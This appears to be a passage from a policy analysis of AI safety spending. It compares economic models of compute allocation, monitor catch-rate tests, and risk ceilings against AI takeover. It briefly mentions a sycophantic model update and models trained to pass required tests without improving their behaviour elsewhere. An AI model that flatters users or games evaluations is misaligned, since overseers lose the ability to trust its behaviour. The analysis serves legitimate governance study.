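The risk without any spending, *δ*₀, is 1%, and the fraction that money can remove, *φ*, is one half. The constant *a* depends on effectiveness, which Jones defines as the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP on it. His baseline is 0.5. With these inputs and a ten-year period, the best share of GDP to spend each year is the *s* that solves:

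*e*ᵃˢ = 0.61 × *a* × (1 − *s*)², where *a* = −10 × ln(1 − effectiveness)

The 0.61 is the 0.5% removable risk multiplied by about 122 years of consumption, which is the discounted value of a typical person's remaining life ten years from now.

At a low effectiveness of 0.2, *a* is 2.23 and both sides equal about 1.17 when *s* is 7.2%. At a high effectiveness of 0.8, *a* is 16.1 and both sides equal about 7.5 when *s* is 12.5%.

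| Effectiveness | Best share of GDP per year | Removable risk eliminated | Risk of extinction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |

As methods improve, they justify more spending at first, because each dollar achieves more, but eventually less, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk. At an effectiveness of 0.99, the best share would fall to about 7%, nearly the same as at 0.2. If effectiveness is below about 0.15, society should spend nothing. The same logic applies to a company, with lost revenue in place of lost lives.

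The best share also depends on the other inputs. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% lowers it from 15.8% to 8.3%, and a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending. If people also valued one future generation as large as the present one, the share would rise to 29.5%. Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but it was zero in 33% of them.

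These are shares of national income, so they can't serve as a target for one company's compute. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly seven times Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate. The money could go to governments, universities or biological defences as well as to developers.

Nobody has measured how well such spending works, and Jones's baseline assumption about the effect of the first dollars is rather pessimistic. Under that assumption, spending 1% of US GDP every year for a decade, or about $2.9 trillion, would lower the risk of extinction only from 1% to about 0.97%. That would still be worth the money if each life is valued at $10 million. But if a few billion dollars of well-chosen research could remove most of the danger, the right amount would be far below 1% of GDP. Jones makes a good case that the stakes could justify very large sums,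 but his model can't be used to tell whether developers now spend too little, because that depends on how much the next billion dollars would reduce the risk.

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, and call the present underinvestment "colossal". However, they calculate the value of making a good outcome certain, which no one is offering to do. A programme that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth much less.

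### What a company could reallocate: Gan's model

Gan models a single developer's compute, so his percentages are easier to compare with the proposed minimums. In his starting allocation, which he calls "full speed", 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The scenario begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends 18 months later, when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The developer's total compute doubles every six months.

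The danger at any moment has two sources, models already in use and the step up to more capable ones. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

danger per month = (danger from current models + danger from new capabilities) × *e*⁻ˢ

*H* is the total of this danger over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ. At full speed *H* is about 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

Half of the company's safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

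speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Nearly tripling safety's share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

Gan then limits how much customers can lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. This value also grows with the square root of compute, so if a company permanently reduces customers' share of compute from 45% to *i*, customers lose 1 − √(*i* / 45%) of the value. The loss reaches 11.5% when *i* is 35.2%. The company can therefore move 9.8 percentage points to safety, which raises safety's share of compute to 14.8%.

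Timing matters too, though less than the amount. All three changes in the table take the same 11.5% from customers, leave capability research at 50% and do not delay any new models.

| Allocation | Safety share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
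| Twelve stages | More than 33%, falling to 5% | Less than 17%, rising to 45% | 51% |

In this model, safety work is more worthwhile early on. Customers lose less then, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them, and what researchers learn reduces the danger from every later model. In the twelve-stage version, safety's share falls back to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. ptd proposes the opposite order, with a minimum that rises as models improve.

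Gan's order depends on early lessons remaining useful and on the danger ending after 18 months. If, as models improved, safety research became more than about three times as productive, waiting could be better. This is possible because more capable models could do more of the research. The AI Futures Project argues for this reason that time is most valuable late in the process, but it is discussing when to slow down, whereas Gan's early safety work causes no delay.

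Under a milder assumption of a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the same approach lowers the chance to 14%. Gan kept the assumed benefit of safety research in proportion, so *H* falls by about half in both cases, and the milder case isn't independent support for the result.

### When capability research should pay

The company could instead take the chips from capability research, but that would delay the end of the research. Which option is better for customers depends on how much compute they can use once the research chips are free. If they can immediately use all of it, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose more from a delay than from giving up some compute earlier. If they can't use more than 45%, they lose little from a delay. Customers lose the same amount either way if their share rises to about 64%.

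If customers can't use the extra chips, the best constant allocation cuts capability research from 50% to 40.7%, raises safety to 14.3% and leaves customers at 45%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 55%, compared with 58% when the extra chips for safety come from customers' share, and new models arrive up to 1.2 months late.

If society is willing to accept a larger loss of services, capability research should also give up compute, because customers who have already given up much of theirs value the rest more highly. When the limit on that loss is 69% instead of 11.5%, the best allocation Gan tested lowers the chance of catastrophe to 21% if capability research also gives up compute, and to 30% if only customers do. Those figures assume customers can use every freed chip.

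Where the compute should come from depends on how one values customers' services. If their value levels off faster than the square root of compute, the compute should come from capability research, even when customers could use every freed chip. If their value levels off more slowly, taking compute from customers may sacrifice less, even when they couldn't use every freed chip. Gan assumed the square root, and a regulator would need evidence about demand before relying on it.

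### Why these results aren't forecasts

Gan's most important input, how much safety research helps, is based on a judgement. The AI Futures Project wrote, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed transition might carry a 75% chance of AI takeover and that careful regulation might reduce it to around 40%. Gan took the 40% to be the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends on that judgement. If safety research is much less productive, the same chips will reduce the risk by less.

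The model also leaves out things that could change the answer. In it, the company has no private motive to resist the rules, a regulator can see how the company uses every chip, and rivals don't respond. In reality, a competitor might speed up when it sees a company slow down, and auditors may not be able to tell safety research from capability research.

Gan also does not identify a safe level of spending. His best allocation under the main limit still leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. His results are more useful for comparing ways to use a limited amount of compute. For example, they suggest that a company able to devote an average of 15% of its compute to safety might do better to start above 30% and reduce the share later.

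### Requiring results instead of a share

A regulator could require outcomes instead of a minimum spending share. For example, it might require that a model break the rule on self-harm in fewer than one in 1,000 test conversations, that monitors catch at least 95% of planted breaches, and that the company investigate a serious alert within 24 hours.

Outcome rules let a company keep the savings from a better method. Anthropic cut the extra compute for its weapons filters from 23.7% to about 1%. This improvement would have moved the company further from compliance with a minimum share that counted filters, but an outcome rule would have let it meet the same standard with less compute. Outcome rules also prevent companies from complying by spending money on research that doesn't work.

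Tests have to be large enough, though. Suppose an outside tester plants 100 breaches and passes any company that catches at least 95. A monitor that catches 90% of breaches on average would pass about 6% of the time, while one that catches 95% on average would fail about 38% of the time. Planting 1,000 breaches would make it much easier to tell the two apart, and this could be automated fairly cheaply. Outsiders should choose the breaches, so that a company can't plant easy ones.

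If a deadline starts when a company notices an incident, a company that rarely looks will have few deadlines to meet. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 hacking incident about seven months later, so a rule that counted only the time after discovery would have missed most of the delay. Starting the deadline at the incident would give companies a reason to search sooner.

Even a well-designed test covers only failures someone has thought of. OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so its flattering GPT-4o update could have passed any outcome requirement based on them. Companies may also train models to do well on the required tests without improving their behaviour elsewhere. Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and replacing them often, which means paying for new tests indefinitely.

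Outcomes are hardest to measure for the most severe risks, because a catastrophe can't serve as a test. The AI Futures Project proposes that independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk in advance, and that the government set a ceiling. Its example ceiling is roughly a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover for each of three companies. Per hour, that is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, for a much worse event. A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk, which for three companies at 1% a month would be about 42% over 18 months, or about 60% over 30 months if development were slower.

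The group considers a risk ceiling the best approach in principle. It slows companies down only when that makes them safer, and it rewards measures that a compute share doesn't count, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a design that is less efficient but easier to monitor. The group admits that the approach relies on competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies. Governments could also abuse it more easily than a fixed share, because an official who wanted to punish one company could dispute a subjective risk estimate. And a company trying to stay under this month's ceiling has little reason to fund research that might produce results in three years.

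Fixed shares do better on that last point. Gan tested constant shares chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the main case, the best of them came within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could have achieved with a constant share, as long as safety work didn't also improve capabilities. When it did, the gap reached 5.9 points if customers could use the freed chips. A regulator could therefore set a minimum share for long-term research without knowing exactly what the research will produce, provided the regulator can recognise work that makes models more capable.

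Outcome rules don't remove the need to track compute either. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. Likewise, a required catch rate means little if the monitors cover only some of the company's agents. Testers can count the failures of filters and monitors, so a regulator could require a catch rate for them, along with proof that they cover all the relevant compute. Long-term research has no such measure, which is the best argument for a minimum share. The AI Futures Project suggests first trying a minimum of 5% to 20%, mainly to find out whether the publication rules work.
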